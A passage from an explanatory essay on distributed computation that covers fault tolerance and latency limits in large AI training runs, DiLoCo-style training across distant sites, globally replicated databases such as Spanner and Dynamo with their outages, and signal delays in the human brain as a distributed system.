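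Tensor parallelism over the same cable would be limited by travel time instead. In a model with 120 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer, each training step requires at least 480 exchanges in sequence, half in the forward pass and half in the backward pass. At an eighth of a second each, they would take a minute even if the messages were tiny.

### What happens when a chip fails

A barrier makes a large cluster fragile, because every GPU has to work for any of them to make progress. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. Automatic recovery still kept the run doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

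The standard way to recover from a failure is to load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the other numbers that training needs. After a failure, the whole cluster goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Saving checkpoints more frequently reduces the repeated work, but *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that they are too large to save at every step and that frequent saving slows training.

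Restarting the whole job after each failure works less well as clusters grow. If each link between a GPU and the network fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 such links loses one about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate, and link failures are only part of the problem. Salpekar and colleagues found that a job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of up to 10 minutes. With 10-minute restarts, only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would go to training.

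Spare GPUs save the job from waiting up to five minutes for replacements. But the GPUs must also reconnect, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta's solution is to restart only the copy of the model that contains the failed GPU and let the others continue.

The restarted copy then has to become identical to the rest without making them wait. Suppose it is ready to return during step 510. While the other copies process their data, it loads the parameters as they stood at the start of that step. When the others exchange gradients, it contributes a gradient of zeros. This leaves the sum unchanged, but the returning copy also receives the sum and makes the same update, so all the copies match at the start of step 511.

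With this method, Salpekar and colleagues reduced the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time from 44% to 80%. The model learns from slightly less data in each step while a copy is missing. They found no significant effect on its final quality, though they had to extrapolate this from tests with 256 GPUs.

A GPU that slows down can be nearly as harmful as one that stops, because the others wait for it at every barrier. *MCCL* cites measurements in which network congestion caused slowdowns that lasted 72 minutes on average.

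### Errors that nobody notices

Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it is a mild kind of Byzantine fault because no attacker is involved. The all-reduce spreads the error by adding the bad gradient to the sum that every copy of the model uses, so the copies stay identical but all have the same error.

*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed silent corruption for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. In Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems of this kind caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

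Meta now looks for faulty machines by running the same short training job several times, with settings that should always give the same result, and comparing the outputs. Repeating all the work of a real run would at least double the computation. ByteDance's system instead checks for sudden jumps in the model's error or in the size of the gradient. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that the fault has already affected training by the time these jumps appear.

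### The latency wall

Even a cluster that never failed would eventually gain nothing from more chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled this limit for a training run with a three-month deadline, assuming GPUs that work perfectly.

Training consists of many steps that must happen in order, and each step passes through the model's layers in order. In the terms of parallel computing, this chain is the span of the training run. Epoch AI's version of the calculation assumes the following:

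- The model trains on 20 tokens for each parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation.
- Each step uses a batch of four million tokens.
- The model has 120 layers, so a step contains at least 480 matrix multiplications in a row.
- Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time for the GPUs to exchange results.

A step therefore takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. At four million tokens each, they cover 7.2 quadrillion tokens, enough to train a model of 360 trillion parameters. The training would take roughly 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> arithmetic operations. A larger model would need more steps than fit in three months, no matter how many GPUs the developer bought.

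In symbols, the largest number of parameters is

*N* = *tB*/(80*L*ℓ),

where *t* is the length of the run, *B* the batch size in tokens, *L* the number of layers and ℓ the minimum time for each multiplication. Since both the model and its training data grow, the total computation grows as the square of *N*. Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers therefore raises the limit fourfold.

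Distance affects the limit through ℓ. If every multiplication had to wait an eighth of a second for a message between Amsterdam and Sydney, the largest model would have about 26 billion parameters, and training it would take about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run known in 2024 used more than 600 times as many operations. The formula doesn't apply to two sites that exchange only gradients, because they wait for messages from each other once per step instead of 480 times.

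Efficiency starts to fall long before the wall, at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. To finish a larger run on time, more GPUs have to share each step, so each one gets smaller matrices to multiply. Smaller matrices require more data movement for the same amount of arithmetic, as do smaller blocks in a processor's local memory. At low precision, an H100 needs matrices about 900 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic units busy. With smaller ones, it spends part of its time waiting for its own memory and more time waiting for other GPUs. A developer can go beyond this threshold by buying more hardware, but each chip does less work.

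### How firm the limits are

Batch size is the most uncertain part of the model. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond the critical batch size, further accuracy hardly helps and the extra data is mostly wasted. Larger and better models can use larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical size grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters. Epoch AI also tried a faster growth rule, from research that appeared just before its article, which moved the point where efficiency falls from 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A rule from the Chinese company DeepSeek moved it to 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that rather optimistic.

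They also know little about how many layers a model needs. They inferred their rule for depth from models that other researchers had trained, and nobody had tested whether those models had the best balance of width and depth. If wider, shallower models worked as well, much larger training runs would be possible.

Hardware can move the limits too, but probably less. The 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> figure assumes that only the eight GPUs within each server have very fast connections. Extending those connections to the whole cluster would raise the figure to 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>, and cutting all latencies to a tenth as well would raise it to 5 × 10<sup>31</sup>. Some newer systems already connect a full rack of GPUs this way, so the original figure is probably too low for them. Latency has improved more slowly than the other measures of GPU performance since 2017.

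The largest runs are still below the lowest of these limits. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as the largest known run. Two sets of estimates on the forum LessWrong, *My picture of the present in AI* and *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, put the newest frontier models of 2026 at around 10<sup>27</sup> or slightly more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), computation in frontier runs has been growing fivefold each year. At that rate, runs would reach 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2028.

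The clusters are also growing quickly. In November 2026 the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a site's size doesn't show how many chips work on one model, because a site can run many jobs at once.

### Copies that drift apart and merge

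A developer training one model at several distant sites can relax the rule that all copies match after every step. In DiLoCo, a method from Google, each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their updates.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0 in both Amsterdam and Sydney. After 24 steps on different data, Amsterdam's copy has 1.4 and Sydney's has 1.2, so the average change is 0.3. Simple averaging would set both copies to 1.3. DiLoCo instead treats the average change as a gradient and applies momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been rising for several rounds, it ends up above 1.3. This method produces much better models than simple averaging.

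The sites now communicate once every 24 steps instead of every step. For the trillion-parameter model, that means 16 seconds of traffic about every eight minutes. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the parameters into fragments and merges one fragment at a time, which avoids the burst of traffic. With 24 fragments, the cable is busy for about 0.7 seconds in each 20-second step, and the GPUs can keep computing meanwhile. The sites' full copies are then never identical, because some fragments have always drifted since their last merge.

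Both versions still have to wait for a site that fails. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that wait and describes the tradeoff in terms of the CAP theorem. Ordinary training puts consistency first and stops when a part fails, whereas the new method puts availability first. Each site trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its model to a central program. Once fragments have arrived from a minimum number of sites, the program merges them and sends back the result. Each site then replaces its own version of the fragment with the merged one, so it loses any change it made to that fragment while the messages were in transit.

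The program also uses vector clocks, which extend Lamport's method of numbering events. Every message lists the latest step its sender has recorded for each part of the system. This lets the system save a consistent checkpoint even though its parts never pause at the same moment.

Quality dropped slightly in Google's tests. The table compares average benchmark scores for ordinary training and for eight separately trained copies, without any failures.

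| Model | Test | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters | Text | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| 5 billion parameters | Images | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Model with experts, 2.8 billion parameters active | Text | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| Model with experts, 2.8 billion parameters active | Images | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, 88% of its training time went to useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when ordinary training could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

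In another test, the model did worse when its copies were too independent, but a little coordination was enough to prevent this. Google trained a smaller model on eight groups of chips with different speeds. When the central program waited for all eight groups before each merge, the model scored 54.4 on text and 37.6 on images, but the chips were idle 16% of the time. When it merged as soon as any one group was ready, the chips were never idle, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding a short wait, so that more groups could join each merge, raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 with no idle time.

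These results come from models of up to nine billion parameters, and the frontier models of 2026 are probably around a thousand times larger. The Google team reports that the method improves relative to ordinary training as models grow, but this trend may not continue at frontier scale.

Some training has also been done over real distances. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) describes Photon, a similar system that trained models of up to seven billion parameters at as many as five sites on different continents. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of two to five billion bits a second, and the model matched one trained in a single data centre.

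*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further. It keeps disagreement between the copies low but never makes them all equal, even at a merge. Its models learned about as well as DiLoCo's or slightly worse. Such a system doesn't fully meet even eventual consistency while it is running, yet it can still produce one useful model. Learning seems to tolerate small differences between copies much better than a bank account or an order to a ship would.

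### A running model fits in a rack or two

A finished model takes up far less space than the cluster that trained it. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates how large a model can be if its parameters fill half the memory of the machine that runs it, leaving the other half for users' conversations. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes of fast memory. Half of that holds 14 trillion parameters at four bits each. Its guess for a frontier model of 2026 is about 10 trillion parameters, so a complete working copy could fit in a single rack.

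A model can run on several racks in a pipeline, but each added rack slows its output. To produce each token or small group of tokens, the chips must read all the parameters from memory, and each rack must wait for the one before it. On GB200 racks, each such pass takes about 12 milliseconds per rack, plus 12 in total for the stored conversation. If the model has to write 80 tokens a second and gets three tokens from each pass by guessing ahead, a pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. Two racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, so the limit is two racks, or about 28 trillion parameters. The distance between racks adds almost no delay, since light crosses those few metres in nanoseconds.

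The rest of a large site can run more copies. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At 140 kilowatts per rack, that is enough for more than 6,000 GB200 racks, each of which could hold a separate copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model. These copies would stay identical without exchanging messages, because using a model doesn't change its parameters. But a copy in one rack would have no information from conversations in the other racks. If the developer wanted every copy to keep learning from all the conversations, the copies would have to exchange gradients or merge their parameters again, as in training.

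## Worldwide databases and how they live with the impossibility results

Google and Amazon run databases that span continents, and these are the closest existing thing to the tanker reasoner's shared memory. The theorems still hold, but the engineers who built these databases change the conditions that the theorems assume, and each change has a drawback.

### Clocks with a known error

*Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes a Google database that can keep copies of its data all over the world. The database splits its data into many groups, and the sites that hold a group use Paxos, with a leader, to agree on each write. Spanner is linearizable even across groups. If one write finishes before another begins, the first gets the earlier timestamp, wherever the two take place.

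Ordinary clocks aren't accurate enough for this. Suppose Amsterdam leads the group that holds the ship's course, and Sydney leads the group that holds dry-dock bookings. Amsterdam's clock is 2 milliseconds fast and Sydney's is 3 milliseconds slow. At time 1,000 (in milliseconds), Amsterdam changes the course to "port" and stamps the change 1,002. Sydney books the dock at 1,001 and stamps the booking 998. Anyone who then reads the records as of time 1,000 sees the dock booked but the ship still on its old course.

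Google's solution is TrueTime, a clock service that returns an interval certain to contain the true time. Each data centre has several master clocks. Most use GPS and the rest use atomic clocks, because the two kinds fail for different reasons. The other machines each check several masters every 30 seconds and ignore any that are clearly wrong. Between checks, each machine allows for its own clock drifting by up to 200 microseconds a second, so the possible error climbs from about 1 millisecond to 7, then drops back at the next check. With an error of 4 milliseconds, the two writes go as follows.

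1. Amsterdam receives the course change at true time 1,000. Its clock reads 1,002, so TrueTime returns the interval from 998 to 1,006.
2. Amsterdam stamps the change with the latest possible time, 1,006.
3. It then waits until even the earliest possible time is later than 1,006, which happens just after true time 1,008. Only then does it confirm the change and let anyone read it.
4. Sydney receives the booking at true time 1,009. Its clock reads 1,006, the interval runs from 1,002 to 1,010, and Sydney stamps the booking 1,010.

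The third step is called commit wait. Without it, Amsterdam could have confirmed the change at once, and a booking at 1,001 would have received the stamp 1,002, which is earlier than 1,006. Commit wait always keeps the order right because the first stamp is already in the past when Amsterdam confirms the change, the second write starts after that, and a stamp is never earlier than the start of its write. The wait lasts about twice the error, or 8 milliseconds here, and in Spanner it usually overlaps with the exchange of messages that Paxos needs anyway.

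All of this fails if a clock strays outside its interval. Google considers that risk small because it has recorded six times as many faulty processors as faulty clocks. If the master clocks become harder to reach, the intervals widen and Spanner slows down.

Shared timestamps also let Spanner schedule a simultaneous change, as the two tugs did. To change a database's layout, Spanner picks a future moment, and thousands of servers switch to the new layout at that moment by their own clocks. Timestamps also let any site read the database as it stood at an earlier moment from its own copies, without contacting a distant leader, as long as those copies are complete up to that moment. In a healthy group with no new writes, the copies may be up to 8 seconds behind. A mind with such a memory could consult an exact record of its whole state several seconds ago, even though no part of it knew the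 whole current state.

### A majority is still far away

Good clocks settle the order of events, but writes must still wait for messages to travel between sites. If Amsterdam leads a group with copies at all five of the reasoner's sites, each write needs replies from two others. The nearest are Toronto and São Paulo, and São Paulo is about 9,800 km away. Even over a straight fibre, the write takes at least 96 milliseconds, and the commit wait can easily finish in that time.

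Google's advertising system, F1, kept three copies of its data on the east coast of the United States and two on the west coast. Over 24 hours, Corbett and colleagues recorded these averages from the east:

| Operation | Average time | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 8.7 ms | 21.5 billion |
| Write at a single site | 72.3 ms | 31.2 million |
| Write at several sites | 103.0 ms | 32.1 million |

Distance explains only part of the difference, because writes that needed the same records also had to wait for one another. But only about one operation in 340 was a write, so slow writes mattered less than they would in a mind that constantly revised its shared plans.

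The 1985 impossibility result has a practical effect when a leader fails. Each leader in Spanner holds a lease that normally lasts 10 seconds and must be renewed by a majority of its group. In one test, the engineers killed every server at the site that held all the leaders. Reads almost stopped, and recovered fully only about 10 seconds later, when the old leases had expired and every group had a new leader. When the engineers gave the leaders a warning and time to hand over first, throughput fell by only 3% to 4%.

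### How rare a partition can be

Eric Brewer, whose conjecture became the CAP theorem, later joined Google. In 2017 he argued that Spanner is in effect both consistent and available. He conceded that it gives up availability during a partition, as the theorem requires, but said this hardly ever matters. Google's data centres communicate over the company's own network, and each typically has at least three independent fibres, so one cut fibre can't isolate a site. Inside Google, Spanner was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of outage a year, and the teams that used it could treat it as always available.

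The network caused only 7.6% of Spanner's incidents, while users' own mistakes, such as overloading the database, caused 52.5%. Single data centres and regions did lose contact with the rest, but no large set of sites ever lost contact with another large set. These figures count incidents without weighing the damage, and Brewer acknowledged his bias as a Google employee. Still, they are good evidence that an owner with enough money can make partitions rare. A mind that rented its cables from other companies would have less control. Redundant cables also don't protect against software bugs, which caused the two largest outages by hitting every copy of a database at once.

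### A cart that always accepts another item

Amazon had the opposite priority. All Things Distributed's *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007) describes a database for services such as the shopping cart, where refusing a customer's purchase is worse than showing an outdated list. Dynamo usually keeps three copies of each record and counts a write as successful once two machines have it. If some of the usual machines are unreachable, others store the data and pass it on later. A service can also choose to require only one machine, in which case Dynamo refuses a write only if every machine is unavailable.

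Two sides of a broken network can therefore both change one cart. Dynamo detects this with vector clocks. Suppose the cart holds a rope and a lamp, and machine A has written it twice, so the cart's label is (A: 2). During a network cut, the customer removes the lamp through machine B, which labels its version (A: 2, B: 1). The customer then adds a coat through machine C, which can't reach B and labels its version (A: 2, C: 1). Neither label includes everything in the other, so neither version replaces the other. When the network recovers, Dynamo returns both, and the shop's software merges them into a cart with a rope, a lamp and a coat. The merge never loses an added item, but it can bring back a deleted one unless the software keeps a separate record of deletions.

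Conflicts were rare. Over one day, 99.94% of the cart service's requests found exactly one version. Extra versions mostly came from many programs writing at once, and rarely from failures or human shoppers. A mind made of software would behave more like those programs than like shoppers, so it might have conflicts much more often.

DynamoDB, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) now sells to other companies, has a cruder default. According to AWS's *Using DynamoDB global tables*, a write usually reaches the other regions within a second. If two regions change the same item before hearing from each other, the later timestamp wins, and the system's logs don't record the conflict. If Amsterdam writes "port" and Sydney writes "sail on" a tenth of a second later, both get a confirmation, and Amsterdam isn't told that its order was overwritten. AWS's *How DynamoDB global tables work* warns that when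 several changes are made together, another region may briefly show only some of them, so money being transferred between two accounts could appear in both or in neither.

Since June 2025, customers have been able to choose strong consistency instead. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB global tables with multi-Region strong consistency is now generally available* (2025) describes applications that are "always available and always read the latest data from any Region". Read literally, that claim contradicts the CAP theorem. AWS's own guide is more careful, explaining that a region that loses contact with both of its partners can answer only with data that may be out of date. The strong mode requires exactly three regions, all in the United States, all in Europe or all in the Asia-Pacific group, so Amsterdam and Sydney couldn't share such a table.

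### One home for each record

The most common way to avoid a worldwide wait is to avoid decisions that need worldwide agreement. AWS advises applications to use only the database in their own region, and customers who write in several regions to route those writes so that they don't conflict, for example by giving every item a home region. Spanner's users can similarly keep, say, three copies of one person's data in Europe and five copies of another's in North America. Corbett and colleagues expected most applications to keep all their copies within one part of the world, accepting less protection against a large disaster in return for speed.

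The tanker reasoner could keep each ship's records near the ship. With copies in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt, the majority needed for a decision about a ship in the North Sea is only a few milliseconds away. When the ship sails for the Indian Ocean, its records can move there too. Spanner's designers expected such a move to take a few seconds for 50 megabytes, with reads and writes continuing meanwhile. Only a choice involving both fleets, such as which ship gets the last dry dock, has to wait for a distant reply.

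This works better when more of the decisions can be made separately. In F1, each set of records usually belonged to one customer. More than 100 million sets were stored whole, and fewer than 6,000 had to be split. Yet about half of F1's writes involved several sites. Such writes get slower as more groups take part. In a test at three sites, they took 17 milliseconds with one group, 43 with 50 and 151 with 200. A mind organized by home regions would be fast because it would rarely act as a whole, but a thought that drew on everything it knew would still be slow.

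### Sending customers to the working side

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, goes further than Brewer in *Let's Consign CAP to the Cabinet of Curiosities* (2024), arguing that the theorem is nearly irrelevant to people who build cloud services, even when partitions happen. Suppose a service has seven customers and a partition leaves six of them connected to a majority of its copies. Those six can have both consistency and availability, and so can the seventh if the service redirects that customer's requests to the majority side. This works because a fault that isolates a data centre usually leaves the customers' own internet connections intact. No customer would notice the partition, although the service would still be unavailable by Gilbert and Lynch's definition.

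Brooker thinks engineers should worry more about other tradeoffs, such as the one between consistency and speed. He makes an exception for devices that often lose their connection, including phones, environmental sensors and equipment in space. If a phone loses its connection in a lift, nothing can redirect it to another server, so its software must either refuse changes or accept them and merge them later.

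The argument only partly works for a distributed mind. The tanker is like one of Brooker's customers, because it can take its orders from Amsterdam by satellite if Sydney drops out. But redirecting the ship's messages doesn't reconnect the half of the reasoner that runs in Sydney, and whatever those machines have just learned stays there until the link returns. The mind can therefore remain available to the world while part of it is cut off from the rest. A mind with parts on Earth and Mars would be split this way every time the Sun blocked their signals, so its designers would have to plan for partitions, as designers do for the systems Brooker lists as exceptions.

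### Forty-three seconds and a day of repairs

Even a short partition can do lasting damage if a system handles decisions and data differently. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes such a partition at the company, which hosts software projects. During routine maintenance, its main data centre on the US east coast lost contact with its network hub there for 43 seconds. The program that chose which databases should accept writes used Raft, a consensus algorithm like Paxos. The program's nodes on the west coast and in an eastern cloud service formed a majority and moved the role of accepting writes to databases in the west, as their settings allowed.

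The databases, however, copied their data in the background. When the cut came, the east had already accepted a few seconds of writes that had not reached the west. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 such writes. By the time the engineers understood the problem, the west had taken more than 30 minutes of new writes. GitHub's machines had agreed on a leader, but the east and west each had writes that the other lacked.

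Going back to the east would have discarded customers' newer work, but staying in the west forced programs in the east to send most of their database requests across the country, which many of them couldn't handle. GitHub chose to protect the data and accept a degraded site. Its engineers restored terabytes of backups, then waited for dozens of copies to catch up while users saw information that was hours old. Normal service returned after 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the cut. Afterwards GitHub decided to stop its software from moving leading databases between regions.

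Ayende's *Analyzing the GitHub outage* cites the episode against a claim that guaranteeing consistency reduces availability very little. The outage shows that partitions still happen, but it is weaker evidence against that claim because GitHub's databases didn't guarantee consistency. Spanner would not have confirmed those 954 writes until a majority of copies had them. But every write would then have had to wait for that majority, and if reaching it meant crossing the country, GitHub's programs would have had the same trouble with delays on an ordinary day.

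### Outages without a partition

The failure at AWS in October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours and involved no partition. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DNS, the internet's address directory. One program regularly made new plans for DynamoDB's DNS entries, and three independent copies of a second program applied the plans. Each copy checked once, before it started applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the current one.

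One copy made this check and then ran into unusual delays, while a second copy applied a much newer plan. The first copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the second copy deleted while clearing out old plans. This left the entry for the Northern Virginia region empty, so customers' programs couldn't find the database there. The first copy's check had been correct, but it was out of date by the time the copy acted. Paxos avoids this kind of mistake because every site compares proposal numbers at the moment it accepts a proposal.

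Engineers restored the directory in under three hours, but by then other systems had failed. The software that manages AWS's rental servers needs DynamoDB to renew its lease on each server every few minutes. When the database came back, so many leases had expired that attempts to renew them timed out, and the retries added to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited new requests and restarted machines. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could keep using those copies throughout, although updates to and from Virginia arrived late.

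A more tightly unified system would have the opposite weakness, as a Google outage in June 2025 illustrates. According to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025), someone added a policy with blank fields to Spanner tables, and Spanner copied it around the world within seconds. The blank fields made the software that checks customers' requests crash repeatedly. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* reports that the outage lasted about seven and a half hours. The database had worked correctly, and every region had the same faulty policy. A mind with a strongly consistent memory could spread a false belief just as quickly, so it might do better to test important changes in one region first.

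### What each workaround costs

Engineers can use different workarounds for different parts of a system. Most of these databases also assume that their own machines are honest, as Dynamo does explicitly, so they avoid the extra nodes and messages needed to tolerate Byzantine faults.

| Theorem | What engineers change | What they pay |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus can't be certain to finish if messages have no time limit and a node may crash | They treat a long silence as a crash | Seconds without a leader, and no guaranteed deadline |
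| Messages with uncertain delays can't create common knowledge | They use clocks with a known maximum error and act at agreed times | Special clocks, and a wait of about twice the error |
| A partition forces a choice between consistency and availability (CAP) | They make partitions rare and send customers to the majority side | Spare cables, and isolated sites that can't write |
| The same theorem | They accept writes on both sides and merge them later | Deleted items that return, or writes that vanish |
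| In a memory with a single order of events, a read and a write together take at least one message delay | They give each record a home region | Slow access from elsewhere, and slow decisions that involve several regions |
| Tasks whose conclusions new facts can overturn need coordination (CALM) | They let some answers be provisional | Corrections and apologies |
| Without signatures, agreement despite *f* Byzantine nodes takes 3*f* + 1 nodes | They trust their own machines | No protection if an intruder controls one of them |

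## The brain as a distributed system

The human brain has no master clock and its wiring is extremely slow, whereas Google could buy accurate clocks and spare cables for its databases. Yet most people feel and act like one person. The brain is also the only large reasoner that can describe its own unity, so researchers can compare how unified a person feels with what the parts of the brain are doing.

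### Forty million times slower than fibre

Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) timed these signals in 74 epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain. They applied a brief pulse of current at one spot and recorded the response elsewhere. In adults the response typically peaked after 20 to 30 milliseconds, whether the signal went to a neighbouring fold or along a bundle between lobes. The long bundles carried signals at about 3 to 6 metres per second and the short ones at 2 to 3. Light in optical fibre travels some 40 million times as fast as signals in the long bundles.

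These speeds are probably a little low for the axons, because the peak of the response includes the time the receiving neurons take to react. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* used the start of the response instead and got about 13 metres per second, but distance explained less than 5% of the variation in its timings. Some activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, spreads much more slowly. *Synchronization of Isolated Downstates (K-Complexes) May Be Caused by Cortically-Induced Disruption* cites a delay of about 120 milliseconds for these waves from the front of the head to the back, almost as long as a message takes from Amsterdam to Sydney.

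Faster axons would take up more room. An axon's speed depends on its thickness and on whether it has myelin, a fatty insulation. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* adds that branch points can slow the signal. In insulated axons, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed of a whole bundle takes about four times the cross-section. The skull has space for only a few thick axons.

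### Why the two halves may have specialized

Most signals between the brain's two hemispheres cross the corpus callosum, a thick band of axons that connects them. Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, estimated that an average insulated axon between the left and right temporal lobes takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way. A computation that needs ten round trips would therefore take more than half a second in travel alone. They conjectured that brains avoid this delay by keeping each detailed, urgent task within one hemisphere, much as a database gives each record a home region. Larger brains have longer axons, so their hemispheres should be more specialized.

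Some anatomical evidence fits the conjecture. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* cites a comparison of seven species, from rats to horses and humans, in which larger brains had fewer callosal axons in proportion to their size. If the hemispheres of a large brain work more independently, they need fewer connections.

*Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues, 2023) tested the conjecture directly and found weaker support, using data on hand or paw preference in 28 species. If Ringo and colleagues were right, species with larger brains should have fewer animals with no preference. The study found no such relation, and only two of its six predictions held. Larger-brained species did have more right-handers, but they also had fewer left-handers, which the conjecture doesn't explain. Paw preference is only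 one kind of specialization, and primates made up much of the sample, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of delay on, for instance, language.

Signal delay may also grow more slowly than brain size. According to *A Slow Axon Antidromic Blockade Hypothesis for Tremor Reduction*, the shortest delays in matching pathways are similar in brains of very different sizes, apparently because larger brains have some thicker axons. Bennett (2026) notes in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* that estimated crossing times differ only about threefold across primates whose brains differ 148-fold in mass.

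Small brains specialize too. *Using Both Sides of Your Brain* lists examples among fish, amphibians and birds, including migratory birds that sense the Earth's magnetic field with only the right eye. *Convergent models of handedness and brain lateralization* describes another possible reason for specialization, which is that separating two processes stops them from interfering with each other. Long delays may well have strengthened specialization in large brains, but they can't be its only cause.

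### Colours that arrive before movements

The parts of the brain also finish their work at different times. In 1997 Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki showed people squares that switched between red and green while moving up and down, and asked which colour went with which direction. The answers matched the screen best when the direction changed about 80 milliseconds before the colour did. Without noticing a gap, people were pairing each colour with a movement from slightly earlier, as if they became aware of colour first.

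Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston questioned this explanation in 2002. They found that the mismatch depended on how quickly the squares alternated, and that people reacted about equally fast to changes in colour and changes in direction. The brain may therefore process both at similar speeds and make its mistake when it matches them up. Either way, people can experience events as simultaneous when they happened almost a tenth of a second apart.

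The brain also has no single integration window, the period within which signals must arrive to count as part of one moment. Poeppel (2003) describes two windows for speech, one of 25 to 50 milliseconds and one of 150 to 300. By Ringo and colleagues' estimate, a signal can cross between hemispheres within the short window, but a reply cannot return in time. The long window allows three to six round trips. One hemisphere would then have to process fine details of sound mostly on its own, while both could contribute to recognizing a syllable.

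Choosing what to do seems more strictly serial. Psychologists test this by giving people two quick, overlapping tasks, such as pressing one key for a tone and another for a letter. Suppose a person needs 100 milliseconds to recognize each signal, 200 to choose a response and 100 to move, so that each task alone takes 400. If the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first, the person recognizes it at 150 but is busy choosing the first response until 300. The second response comes at 600, which is 550 milliseconds after its signal.

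Harold Pashler and other psychologists found evidence for a bottleneck of this kind. Making the second signal harder to recognize often adds little delay, because the person can do the extra work while waiting, but making the second choice harder adds the full delay. The bottleneck may not be permanent. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported that after a few sessions of practice, some people could do two simple tasks together almost as fast as either one alone. Like a program's serial fraction, the limit may depend partly on the method used.

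### How the brain could hold together

The brain can cope with delay by predicting. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels two metres in a tenth of a second, so a player who reached for where it had been would miss it. Reppel's *The Mind as a City* even describes the felt present as the brain's best guess, since sensory information can take up to a few hundred milliseconds to reach awareness.

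The flash-lag effect offers some evidence that the brain settles some perceptions after the event, a bit like a database that waits before confirming a write. If a light flashes exactly beside a moving object, people see the object ahead of the flash. Romi Nijhawan proposed in 1994 that the brain extrapolates the object's path to make up for its own delay. But in 2000 David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski made the object reverse direction at the moment of the flash, and people saw it displaced in the new direction, which they couldn't have predicted. The object's movement during roughly the 80 milliseconds after the flash determined what they saw.

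The evidence for prediction is better in the control of movement. People can't easily tickle themselves, presumably because the brain predicts the touch. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had people tickle themselves through a robot that copied their hand movements, and the touch felt more ticklish when the robot lagged by a tenth of a second or more.

Synchronized oscillations are another candidate. If neurons that respond to the same object fire in the same rhythm, other parts of the brain could group their signals without a central clock. In 1989 Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons in a cat's visual cortex fired together when one long bar passed over both of their receptive fields, the areas of the scene they respond to. When two bars moved in opposite directions, the synchrony disappeared. Singer's group later found synchrony between the hemispheres,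 but not in cats whose corpus callosum had been cut. These experiments show that distant neurons can fire in step despite the delays, but not that the brain uses the synchrony to bind their signals together, because connected neurons that respond to the same object might fire together anyway.

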